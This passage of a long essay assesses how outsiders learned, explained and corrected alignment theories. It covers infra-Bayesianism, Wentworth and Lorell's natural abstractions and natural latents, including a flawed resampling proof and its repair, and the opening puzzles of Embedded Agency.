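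When Matolcsi started, he read the problem statements at the top of the posts, saw an "imposing wall of mathematical formulas" underneath, and presumed that the formulas solved a large part of the problems. In fact, the posts contained many definitions and some conjectures, but very few properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and could not prove for AIXI. He added that this was not surprising in retrospect, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. How hard a text is to read is a poor guide to its quality, and readers can respond to the difficulty in opposite ways. Open Philanthropy's reviewers found MIRI's papers hard to assess and came away unimpressed, whereas Matolcsi assumed that something even harder to read must have a lot in it.

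He went through the problems one by one. The last row of the table concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which an agent considers descriptions of the whole universe rather than of its own observations.

| Problem | Matolcsi's judgement in February 2023 |
|---|---|
| Priors that no computer can calculate, and very slow learning | The theory doesn't try to solve this yet |
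| Traps, meaning mistakes that an agent cannot undo | Needs a completely separate theory |
| Non-realizability | An improvement on classical learning theory, but how big is unclear |
| Newcomb-like problems | The theory seems well equipped |
| How to define the simplest hypothesis about the world | A promising attempt, with hardly any proofs |

Matolcsi's most serious objection was to physicalism. The agent's goals concern which computations the universe runs, and a mathematical constraint called the monotonicity principle prevents it from valuing any computation below zero. If somebody offered it an ice cream in return for creating a hell, it would accept, because the ice cream has some value and the torment can't have negative value. Kosoy regarded this as a serious problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that the available universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room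 that the agent could use for something better. He wasn't reassured, and considered physicalism a failed framework.

In April Matolcsi argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle if one accepts a fairly natural assumption. He had also constructed examples of the theory's limits for *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. In one of them, the agent's observations repeatedly spell out a promise in Morse code of a long reward if it takes a low-reward action for a while. Each promise is false and is followed by another. With a sufficiently odd prior, even the best possible Bayesian policy keeps acting on these promises for a substantial part of the agent's life, and Matolcsi argued that an infra-Bayesian policy might too.

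This is the clearest evidence for premise 1, that the theory has content independent of its authors. Matolcsi was mentored by a founder, so he wasn't strictly a newcomer, but someone who merely deferred to Kosoy would not have produced arguments that she had to answer. He used her definitions to derive consequences she did not want, which he could not have done if the theory were vague.

Matolcsi also doubted premise 3, that such content is progress on the original problem. The case for studying ideal agents rests on examples like chess. Nobody can predict what the chess program AlphaZero will do by inspecting its network, but a perfect player never falls for a beginner's trap, and AlphaZero is close enough to perfect that it probably won't either. Matolcsi granted this but asked whether the first dangerous AI systems would be that close to any ideal. He compared them to Napoleon, who had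 goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Understanding the mathematical difference between a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian would hardly have helped the British generals predict his movements, and his schoolteacher could not have used it to raise him as a peaceful citizen. Part of Kosoy's hope, as Matolcsi understood it, is that people will deliberately build AI on principles they understand, which would make the ideal matter more. Matolcsi did not expect anyone to manage this in time. How useful infra-Bayesianism can be depends a good deal on this disagreement, which teaching the theory successfully would not resolve.

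### Internal and external results

Kosoy objected that it was unfair to say physicalism had no results, since the original article proves several theorems. Matolcsi conceded the point but distinguished internal results, which are theorems about a subject's own objects, from external results, which answer questions people had asked before the subject existed. His example was complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Cauchy's integral formula is a beautiful internal result, but the subject became so widely studied because people could also use it to calculate the area under the bell curve and work out how the prime numbers are distributed. Internal results are necessary too, because nobody could have reached the external ones without them.

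Kosoy had linked to a list of five results. Matolcsi classed three as internal, did not understand another, and accepted the one on Newcomb's problem as external. He thought people generally overestimated the number of external results. A group of young researchers had once asked him whether it was feasible yet to integrate several competing scientific theories into one infra-Bayesian model.

Kosoy partly agreed, but argued that the classification depends on the problem one starts with. Most of complex analysis is internal for somebody who cares only about prime numbers, but external if complex functions are the natural way to formalize the original question. Her original problem is to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to be part of that theory, so its results are already somewhat external. She accepted that her bounds for bandits (games in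 which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards) were useful only as simple models, but thought they might be steps towards stronger bounds. She could imagine a bound so powerful that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be a general artificial intelligence, and it would be odd to call such a bound internal.

Kosoy is right that the boundary moves with the problem. However, calling infra-Bayesianism an ingredient of the theory of agents assumes premise 3, which is what an outsider wants to check. Her extreme example works for a different reason. Even people who had never accepted the framework would recognize a general artificial intelligence and want to know about it. A bandit bound doesn't have that advantage yet. She also said she was comfortable with a research programme having only internal results for a long time, if "external" meant useful for existing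 commercial systems. That seems reasonable for a young theory, but outsiders have to trust her judgement in the meantime.

### The dispute over Newcomb's problem

The one result that Matolcsi counted as external is also in dispute. In Larsen's version of Newcomb's problem, one box always holds $1, and Omega puts $100 in a second box if it predicts that the agent will take only the second. Murphy, who wants to keep the agent's reward low, chooses what Omega predicted. The Nirvana trick stops him from choosing a false prediction by giving the agent an infinite reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Taking only the second box is then worth $100, and taking both is worth $1.

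The trick can fail if both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that an agent who sees that box full would take only that box. The table gives the worst-case value of each policy.

| If the second box is empty | If it is full | Omega is never wrong | Omega is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $0 | $99 |
| Take one | Take both | $0 | $1.01 |
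| Take both | Take one | $1 | $99.01 |
| Take both | Take both | $1 | $2 |

Omega should fill the box for an agent with the third policy. But Murphy can suppose that Omega predicted the fourth policy and left the box empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted, and never faces a full one, where it would have acted differently. If Omega occasionally makes mistakes, every situation sometimes occurs, so Murphy would risk giving the agent the infinite reward, and the third policy is best. The theory therefore requires that the environment never depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. Kosoy and Appel call this condition pseudocausality.

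One critic, commenting on Matolcsi's review, thought that the trick solved nothing. The theorist assigns an infinite reward to the unwanted cases so that the agent will ignore them, and the critic thought it would be simpler to cross them out. In the critic's view, the method produces only the result the theorist built into it, as the failure in the transparent version shows. Kosoy replied that a more general form of the theory doesn't need the infinite reward because the contradictory cases have no probability, which is more or less what the critic suggested.

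Her main answer was that the standard decision theories assume the agent already knows how the game works, while a real agent has to learn it. In Matolcsi's account, an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses include laws that link its choice to the contents of the box, and it tries taking one box now and then. In a world without Omega it soon learns to take both boxes, and against Omega it learns to take one. So the theorist supplies the link as a possibility, and the agent learns from experience whether it holds. That seems a good reply to the charge that the theory returns only what people put in.

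Kosoy also mentioned that an ordinary learning agent succeeds at the original Newcomb problem if it plays repeatedly, presumably because it learns that taking one box pays better. The theory's advantage is in the wider class of games where the environment responds to the agent's policy. In these games, she says, ordinary learners can fail, while infra-Bayesian learners provably converge to the best reward, given pseudocausality. Researchers outside the theory have also studied these games. Aryal and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bell and colleagues showing that a common type of learning agent may never settle on the best policy in them. The question is therefore external in Matolcsi's sense, although he was not convinced that it mattered much for alignment.

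The perfect-predictor case stayed unresolved. Kosoy leaned towards the view that no learning agent should be expected to succeed there, and she suspected that somebody could prove this. Her reason was that an agent has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis ruled out. The critic expected more of learning agents. He planned to finish Larsen's explainer and look for recordings of Kosoy's talks, but not to study the theory in depth. The exchange didn't persuade him, but he did take from it the point that the standard decision theories ignore learning.

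### Later introductions and their corrections

After the bounty, another writer posted what they called an improved redistillation, a 28-page document for readers who already knew some topology and measure theory. One reader, who knew linear algebra but little topology, could follow neither this nor the original. They tentatively thought that the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, eliminates those it finds impossible and then judges each option by its worst case. They suspected that this was wrong but didn't know why. Their interpretation is nearly right, but it omits the record of payoffs in excluded cases.

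Another reader offered a short summary and asked for corrections. In its example, someone might accept a bet at 9 to 1 that it will rain tomorrow, and also a bet that it won't rain which pays a third of the stake, but refuse everything in between. This person is at least 10% confident of rain and at least 75% confident of no rain, but has no opinion about whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. Someone replied that the summary was approximately correct. By then, people who hadn't mastered the mathematics could restate the motivation accurately and give their own examples.

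The most thorough introduction is Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which MIRI commissioned and she continued at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. Its five parts so far move from the reasons for developing the theory, through ordinary learning theory, to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem. Most of it uses only the simplest sets of probability distributions. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* also works through a proof from the 2020 sequence in more detail. A reader of the first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, called it the best explanation they had seen, though one such comment is weak evidence.

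The corrections in the comments are better evidence. A reader of the second part noticed that the probabilities a formula gave for different histories did not add up to 1, and another comment pointed out that the definition of loss had changed between two passages. The replies accepted both points. In the third part, Gelb described the agent's policies as a subset of all the rules for responding to a history. A reader asked why, and the reply conceded the error. If two rules both start by pressing the left button and differ only in what they would do after pressing the right one, they can never behave differently, so they are the same policy. The correct construction treats such rules as identical instead of leaving some of them out.

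The same reader also thought that a remark about open sets was redundant, but the reply gave a counterexample. Two readers asked why the measure of regret had so many layers, with ordinary probabilities over laws and the worst case inside each law. Kosoy answered that the probabilities are optional and that her own papers do without them, but that they let an agent give less weight to complicated laws, which are harder to learn.

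Outsiders could thus read the text closely enough to find errors in it, and both sides argued from definitions that anyone could look up. But all three errors were in the exposition, two of them in the part on classical theory. Finding them doesn't reveal any fault in the infra-Bayesian theorems, or give an outsider much reason to think those theorems important.

### Who has extended the theory

Much of the new mathematics still comes from the founders. Kosoy's 2024 thesis and her 2025 paper with Appel extended the regret bounds. In 2026 she and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one class of problems, so at least one non-founder has helped prove new theorems, though with a founder as co-author. These papers partly fulfill Matolcsi's hope that somebody would report better performance guarantees within a year or two. Most of their results are internal by his classification.

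Researchers with no connection to infra-Bayesianism had already proved something close to one of its results. In a comment on Demski's advertisement, Kosoy noted that a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on learning in zero-sum games can be read as proving a bound on infra-Bayesian regret. This is good evidence that the theory's content doesn't depend on the people who developed it, but it also suggests that some of that content already existed under another name.

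Other participants in the MATS programme went beyond exercises and worked on the open problem of developing an infra-Bayesian logic. They did not find a satisfactory semantics (a rule that gives every formula a suitable meaning). Kosoy had already said in 2022 that different versions of the theory had different advantages for such a logic, and that she didn't know whether anyone could combine them.

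The best example of people extending the theory without its founders is the software by Aryal and colleagues. Fourteen participants in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, wrote it with a mentor who was not a founder, and a workshop at a reinforcement learning conference accepted their paper. They describe the software as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Their main practical problem was that, in this theory, a belief is an infinite set of measures. They solved it by using only the corners of the set, which are enough to find the worst case, just as the lowest point of a tilted polygon is always at a corner. The update rule never creates new corners, so the agent can store a short list of them and update each one.

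They cite Gelb's explainers alongside the original posts. Their code is public, so strangers can run it, which makes this a better public test than anything else in the theory's history. The achievement is modest, since the agent handles only simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In the Newcomb experiment it already knew how accurate the predictor was, so that experiment doesn't settle Kosoy's more interesting claim about learning. But the group built something new with the theory, apparently with help from explanations that the founders hadn't written.

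In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, an extension by newcomers raised an outsider's estimate from 30% to 77% if irrelevant theories seldom attract extensions, but only to 46% if half of them do. The lower figure seems more appropriate for infra-Bayesianism, whose core is a zero-sum game against Murphy. Mathematicians have been proving theorems about zero-sum games since the 1920s, so capable newcomers would probably find something to add whether or not the theory described the AI systems that people are worried about.

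## Natural abstractions: explainers that became audits

The people who explained infra-Bayesianism mostly found mistakes in each other's explanations. Those who explained John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions found that some of its central claims had no proof, and in 2025 two readers found that a published proof was wrong. This may be partly because much of the theory needs only ordinary probability, so a reader who doubts a claim can look for a small counterexample.

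### What survives a long chain of whispers

Wentworth's hypothesis is that different minds keep similar summaries of the world, because most details make no difference far away. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Artificial neural networks also seem to represent many concepts that people recognize, though the evidence from networks is mixed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, could still learn different representations.

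Wentworth's first important result, the telephone theorem, is about the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two random bits. Every player passes on the first bit correctly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. After *t* whispers, the second bit is right with probability

(1 + 0.8*ᵗ*)/2,

which is 90% after one whisper, 55% after ten and 50.6% after twenty. A player's mutual information with the original message, meaning how much they can learn about it from what they heard, is 1.53 bits after one whisper and falls towards 1. (One bit is the answer to a yes-no question whose answers are equally likely.)

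The same thing happens in any chain where each link depends only on the one before. Information about the start can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has nearly stopped falling, neighbouring players must draw nearly the same conclusions about the original message. Wentworth replaced the players with successive layers of the world around an object, and proposed that the information about the object still present in the distant layers is its natural abstraction.

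He later approached the same idea from another direction in *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?*, which argues that a good abstraction is highly redundant, meaning that it can be found in many places. For example, anyone can estimate how fast a gear rotates from one small patch, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. One can separate this kind of information from the rest by repeatedly forgetting patches all over the gear, one at a time, and filling each in at random in a way that fits the others. The exact velocity of a single atom soon disappears, but the speed of rotation survives because the other patches preserve it. Wentworth argued that whatever survives this resampling includes everything that survives the telephone game.

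### Three readers sort the claims

By 2023 these ideas were spread across many posts, and readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan set out to summarize the ideas. They met Wentworth to check their understanding and showed him a draft.

They began by separating two hypotheses that readers had been conflating. The universality hypothesis is that most minds learn similar abstractions, and the redundant information hypothesis is that Wentworth's mathematics describes those abstractions correctly. A reader could accept the first and reject the second. They then divided each hypothesis into four smaller claims. One part of universality, for example, is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. According to this claim, nearly all minds track the gear's speed and temperature separately, rather than one of the infinitely many possible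 mixtures of the two, such as speed multiplied by the square root of temperature.

Chan wrote a formal proof of the telephone theorem. Lang did the same, apart from some technical conditions, for a harder result called the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It applies to systems in which each part interacts with only a few others. If a short summary of the data contains everything relevant to such a system's unknown parameters, most of the system follows a distribution from the exponential family, a mathematically convenient type that includes the bell curve. Wentworth had hoped to connect this theorem to redundant information, and had mentioned a proof in his plans for 2022. He told the three privately that the proof was wrong and that he thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. Their article therefore included a correction as well as an explanation. For the results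 about redundant information, they found only proof sketches and informal arguments.

Their list of gaps was long, and the most serious ones were these:

- **Size of the summary.** Wentworth had cited the telephone theorem as a reason to expect short summaries at a distance. But if the players in the game passed on every bit perfectly, the theorem would still hold and the summary would be as long as the message.
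- **Infinite distance.** The theorem describes only what remains in the limit. The gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased it long before anyone could detect it in another galaxy.
- **Choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a box. Their positions then share information, since either one reveals the side. A physicist might instead record their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two numbers may share nothing.
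- **Encoding.** Information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. A good cipher preserves everything in a message, yet nobody without the key can read it. Two minds could have the same abstractions in this sense and be unable to understand each other.

The third gap affects the definition rather than any proof. If redundancy depends on how someone divides up the world, two minds that divide it differently could find different abstractions, which the theory is supposed to rule out.

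The three also doubted that the theory was the best way to find out whether AI systems share human concepts. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had expected to run experiments soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. He had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, and in an image-generating network. The first attempt basically failed and the second went well, but he had not written up either. The three suggested an experiment with handwritten digits, in which a researcher would compute an image's abstraction and check whether it recorded which digit the image showed. They considered this experiment only a starting point and saw several serious problems with it.

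### Wentworth concedes some of it

Wentworth agreed with much of this. He had worked mainly on encoding in the past month, and finite distances had been another major focus. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made too strong a claim about short summaries. His confidence had come from physics, where few quantities survive, and he now thought the general claim might be false.

He did not accept the objection about variables. He thought the structure of space and time gives minds a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, because only nearby things influence each other directly. One of the three replied that describing many particles by their centre of mass is reasonable, even though it mixes variables from all over the system. Even purely local changes of description can mix distant variables if someone applies enough of them in overlapping regions. This seems a strong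 reply, since a theory of natural concepts should include centres of mass.

They also disagreed about precision. Wentworth was trying to get to the right answers quickly. He thought that academics often add formal detail to make their work easy to defend, even when the formalism doesn't fit reality, and he saw little point in helping people find mistakes in formalism he already thought was wrong. The author who replied had not realized from the posts that Wentworth saw the results this way. This is a serious problem for outsiders, because a sketch from someone who expects to replace it deserves much less weight than a theorem, and readers couldn't tell which they were looking at.

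Another reader of the summary was happy to have a single post that made people understand Wentworth's work. A different reader asked how redundancy could account for the number three. This reader had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, but examining the rug reveals nothing about how many objects there are. "Three" is about as natural as a concept can be, so this is a good test of the definition, and newcomers are well placed to supply such tests. Yet another reader pointed out that a theory of what all minds learn should cover learning itself, including which abstractions are feasible to learn.

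Later, one of the three was still proud of the division into claims but less sure that the article had been useful, because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then. The article was partly meant for newcomers to the field, some of whom were too optimistic about the theory's progress.

### Soares asks for the smallest example

Nate Soares reviewed Wentworth's work at about the same time. In 2016, as MIRI's director, he had told Open Philanthropy that the reasoning behind a choice of problems is very hard to transfer to someone else. To follow Wentworth's reasoning, Soares arranged to share a flight with him across the United States. A series of airline mishaps stretched the journey to about 36 hours, and Soares kept asking questions throughout.

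Soares's clearest success concerned a claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. He reduced it to an example with two people and two offers. Someone offers a market of Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. In the next deal, Alice would gain $3 and Bob would lose $1, and Bob refuses. Together the deals would have made each of them $2 richer, so the market has passed up a guaranteed gain. Wentworth took this as a real difference between markets and agents. Soares replied that if Alice and Bob are sufficiently capable, they will accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract before they know whom each deal will favour.

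Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. Soares had made the same objection several times in abstract terms, but it didn't get through until he worked out the example. So even the person who had made the claim needed the distillation. Wentworth presumably understood his own idea, but the general wording hid an assumption that Alice and Bob cannot make side payments, which is easy to see in an example with only two people and a few dollars.

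Soares then tried to do the same for the mathematics of abstraction, concentrating on a version of the resampling result. In this version, once someone knows everything that resampling preserves about an infinite list of variables, the variables far enough down the list provide almost no further information about any particular feature of the system. Soares looked for a finite example to help him understand the theorem and found that there wasn't one, because the theorem needs infinitely many variables. He also constructed a case in which the infinite answer differed from the limit of the finite ones. He didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but he had hoped to learn why people have a concept of windows, and he objected to Wentworth that there are only finitely many windows.

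Soares found another gap in the use of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Wentworth had conflated the information that makes distant parts of the world independent with a summary of someone's observations that keeps everything they reveal about that information. The first can be small even when the second is large. For example, the average of measurements drawn from a bell curve keeps everything they reveal about its centre. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, is also a single number, but keeping less than the full list of measurements loses information about it. Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes a short summary exists, whereas he wanted to know why such summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him.

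Soares came away with "a mix of hope, disappointment, and exasperation". He liked Wentworth's intuitions and shared his goal, but thought that the theorems did not support the English sentences around them. He also never finished his distillation. The review had been delayed so long that he published it with what he called undigested reasons for being unpersuaded, so it was a partly failed explanation as well as a critique. Readers can check the two specific gaps he found, but his view that Wentworth's other technical claims have similar problems is only an impression.

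### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and David Lorell then developed a different formalism, natural latents, which works with finite numbers of things. They introduced the mathematics in an earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, and wrote that the new framework handles approximation well, "which was a major piece missing previously".

A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. It is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once someone knows the latent, learning about one part of the world doesn't help them predict the other parts. The second, redundancy, is that they can work out the latent from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Once someone knows the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one corner of the container doesn't help them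 predict the motion in another, and a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol has no idea of the coin's bias, and regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If the true bias is near one half, the proportion of heads in one batch typically differs from it by about

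√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

so each batch estimates the bias to within about 0.016. The bias mediates perfectly, since the flips are independent for anyone who knows it. It is only approximately redundant, because adding the second batch would reduce the typical error to 0.011, which is worth half a bit of information.

Carol could use a cruder variable, such as whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch gives the same answer more than 98% of the time, and the exceptions occur when the bias is very close to one half. But this variable is a poor mediator because it accounts for only one of the nearly 4 bits of information the batches share. A perfect natural latent would have a zero in both columns of the table.

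| Variable | What the batches still share, for someone who knows it | What the second batch adds about it, for someone who has seen only one batch |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| The more frequent side in the first batch | about 2.9 bits | at most 0.06 bits |

The main theorem links the two conditions. Call the two parts *X*₁ and *X*₂. If *Λ* mediates between them and someone can work out another variable, *Λ*′, from either part alone, then *Λ* determines *Λ*′. The reason is that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have nothing in common except what comes from *Λ*, so anything both of them reveal must come from *Λ* too. For two parts, the approximate version is

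*H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *Λ*) + *H*(*Λ*′ | *X*₁) + *H*(*Λ*′ | *X*₂).

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known, and *I* is the mutual information that remains between the parts. For Carol's coin, the first two terms on the right are zero and the third is 0.058 bits, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds and is reasonably tight.

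Wentworth and Lorell proved the theorem with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains a different proof, which a reader worked out as an exercise to understand the theorem better. The reader could not have done this by only paraphrasing the original, so here the theory passes the test of whether readers can work with it.

### When one mind can translate another's concepts

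Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but use different concepts to explain them. Alice wants to be sure that any concept Bob might use determines hers, provided that his mediates between the two parts. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees this.

The converse has an equally short proof. Bob might use the whole of *X*₁ as his concept. This counts as a mediator, because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. He might instead use the whole of *X*₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice needs a concept that anyone can work out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So natural latents are the only concepts with this guarantee.

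This is arguably an external result. Philosophers were asking how people with different theories of the world can translate each other's words long before anybody defined a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell cite Willard Van Orman Quine, who made the problem famous, and their theorem answers a precise version of it. The theorem also covers finite systems with approximate agreement, which addresses one of the gaps from 2023.

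Two of the other gaps remain. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, which is the problem of choosing variables again. Bob's concept determines Alice's, but working out hers from his could be as hard as breaking a cipher. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't show that a natural latent exists for trees, windows or human wishes.

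### A bounty attracts two readers

The guarantee requires Alice's concept to be deterministic, meaning that each part of the world fixes its value, at least approximately. Many useful concepts don't meet this standard. If Alice adds the result of a private coin toss to a natural latent, the new variable still makes the parts independent, and looking at a second part still reveals nothing new about the variable. But no one else can work out the result of the toss. Wentworth and Lorell call variables that are allowed such randomness stochastic natural latents. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they describe an earlier paper of theirs as mediocre, mainly because it relied on stochastic latents and needed an ugly caveat everywhere.

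They wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists, which would let them ignore the stochastic kind. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and in May they posted a related problem with a bounty of $500 + $500. Anyone with enough mathematics can judge a proof, whereas Wentworth's earlier infra-Bayesian bounty paid for an explanation, which he had to judge by his own sense of understanding.

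That August they announced that they had solved the first problem themselves. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the deterministic latent's error would be at most about nine times the stochastic one's. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result.

Readers were pleased. One had worried that the theory was stuck and now saw that it could progress. Another, who had read only the recap, gave the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from the person's skin, and anyone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin. Neither the mirror nor the skin reveals the exact temperature, but the theorem implies that both reveal some cruder variable,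 such as whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror fogs. One reply called this a good example, and another commenter added that it works only if fogging and goose pimples begin at about the same temperature. The restatement was accurate and the comments improved it, but the proof itself was wrong.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty. Just before they began, Wentworth and Lorell published their proof, so Harwood and Gillen decided to study it instead, to practice the methods and perhaps improve the factor of nine. They recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the flaw after about 20 hours.

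The mistake was in a result the proof depended on, which Wentworth and Lorell had published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling means discarding a latent's value and drawing a new one using only one part of the world. If the latent is redundant, that part contains nearly everything relevant, so the new latent should be almost as redundant as the old. Wentworth and Lorell measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. To make the divergence easier to work with, they replaced it with a simpler formula based on the difference between the square roots of the probabilities.

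The simpler formula is accurate when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, but the proof only ensured that their difference was small. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, dividing both by 100 makes the difference tiny but leaves the ratio at 4, so the formula is still about a fifth too low. At a ratio of 10,000, the formula gives less than a quarter of the right value.

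Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample, in which resampling increased the error more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own calculations but had blamed numerical error. One of the two readers had also blamed numerical error, and spent a full day looking for the supposed bug before they checked the example with exact arithmetic. The first reply to them was that the faulty term might vanish anyway. After more checking, Wentworth and Lorell accepted the objection and worked out a worse case, in which the increase has no limit. They now thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

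The translation theorem was not part of that chunk, since its proof doesn't use resampling, but they had lost the reason for thinking it applied widely. They added a note to the forum version of the paper to tell readers that the supporting proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

### Two repairs

Lorell published a corrected resampling theorem on 31 October 2025, about two weeks after hearing of the error. It replaces the original measure of error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. A probability cannot be more than twice the average of itself and another, so the extreme ratios that broke the first proof cannot occur. After resampling, every error is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell wasn't sure whether the rest of the theory should change to match.

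The larger problem stayed open. Harwood and Gillen worked on it for months, and Harwood posted partial results in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. By January 2026 they had almost proved that in the simplest case, where each part of the world is a fair coin, the best deterministic latent is at most 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one. Searches of larger cases found nothing worse. They also suggested proving the general case by comparing every stochastic latent with three very simple deterministic ones: a constant, a copy of the first part and a copy of the second. A commenter quickly showed that this could not work in general, using the example of two strings of 2*k* random bits that share their first *k*. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but each of the three simple ones has an error of *k* bits. Harwood and Gillen, who had made the first correction, acknowledged this one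 in a reply under their post.

Harwood and Gillen thought that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, which had taken him about a month of work with language models. The constant in his proof is 1,771 instead of nine. Commenters soon used AI models to reduce it to 698 and then 96, while another proof showed that it cannot be lower than about 1.95.

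A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, but there is unusually good evidence that Lorell's proves the right one. Before Lorell's announcement, a commenter had independently written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and with a little extra code, Lorell's proof also established that version. But nobody could yet explain why the theorem is true. Lorell declined to write the proof out in words, joking that it was unfit for human company, and hoped that a simpler proof would reveal something about the problem. One person who had failed to get the same result from an AI model promised to study the proof for as long as it takes, once somebody gets the constant down to a small number.

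### What a correction is worth

An outsider can draw two opposing conclusions from this history. The first is that Wentworth and Lorell's announcements of new theorems deserve caution until somebody else has worked through them. The claim about short summaries, the link between redundancy and the exponential family, and the resampling theorem all turned out to be weaker than they first appeared. Nobody knows the failure rate, because few people have checked the theory's other results as carefully, but three such results in about three years is a lot for a theory this small.

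The other conclusion is that the theory has definite content. Two people who had no part in making it learned the definitions, followed a long argument, and showed within 20 hours that one step was invalid. The authors could not save the step by saying they had meant something else. They also conceded the error quickly, whereas Mochizuki has never conceded the objection to his proof. This is good evidence for premise 1, that what newcomers learn doesn't depend on the authors. Harwood and Gillen were new to this theory but not to alignment research, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary mathematician would have done the same.

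The correction has very little bearing on premise 3, that content of this kind is progress on the original problem. The people who reduced the constant from 1,771 to 96 were extending the theory, but one commenter who had used a lot of compute on this puzzle called it "a fun challenge" and didn't think it was especially important for natural abstractions. A clearly stated puzzle attracts skilled people whether or not the answer matters. Lowering the constant will not show whether an AI system has the same concept of a window as its users.

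Soares's objection about windows is more useful here, although it didn't show that any theorem was false. Lean, which Lorell now uses routinely, would have caught the mistake in the resampling proof. But it would have accepted the theorem about infinitely many variables, because that theorem was presumably true. Finding the problem required someone to remember that the theory was supposed to be about windows, and to count them.

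## Embedded agency: problems that are easy to teach and hard to solve

*Embedded Agency* is almost entirely about problems and has no main theorem, so readers are unlikely to lose sight of its subject. Demski and Garrabrant follow Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she reasons about, and explain what nobody yet knows how to formalize about her.

Demski and Garrabrant released the sequence in 2018, with a hand-drawn version, and posted a lightly rewritten paper version in early 2019. A forum reviewer called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's research agenda. In August 2020 they substantially revised all versions. Bensinger and Demski announced the change in *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*, where Demski said that in many cases the old text had "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". So readers had been pleased with explanations that Demski considered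 incomplete, which is another reason not to rely on readers' satisfaction.

### Four groups of puzzles

Each of the four groups of problems has puzzles that a reader can retell after one reading. Several also have partial answers whose limits are nearly as easy to explain.

| Group | A puzzle | A partial answer | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | A card player gives away a secret by acting sensibly | Follow the plan that looked best before seeing the card | The player must foresee every situation in advance |
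| Embedded world-models | Road builders read a map of their unfinished road and build so as to prove it wrong | Let predictions be random where any definite one would defeat itself | The known models need unlimited computing power |
| Robust delegation | A measure of success stops tracking what people want once someone optimizes it hard | Choose at random among the better options from a trusted source | Nobody knows where to get the trusted source |
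| Subsystem alignment | A program that has always printed 1 may one day print 0 | Prefer short programs, which have less room for hidden exceptions | Observation alone can take uncomputably long to rule out a 0 |

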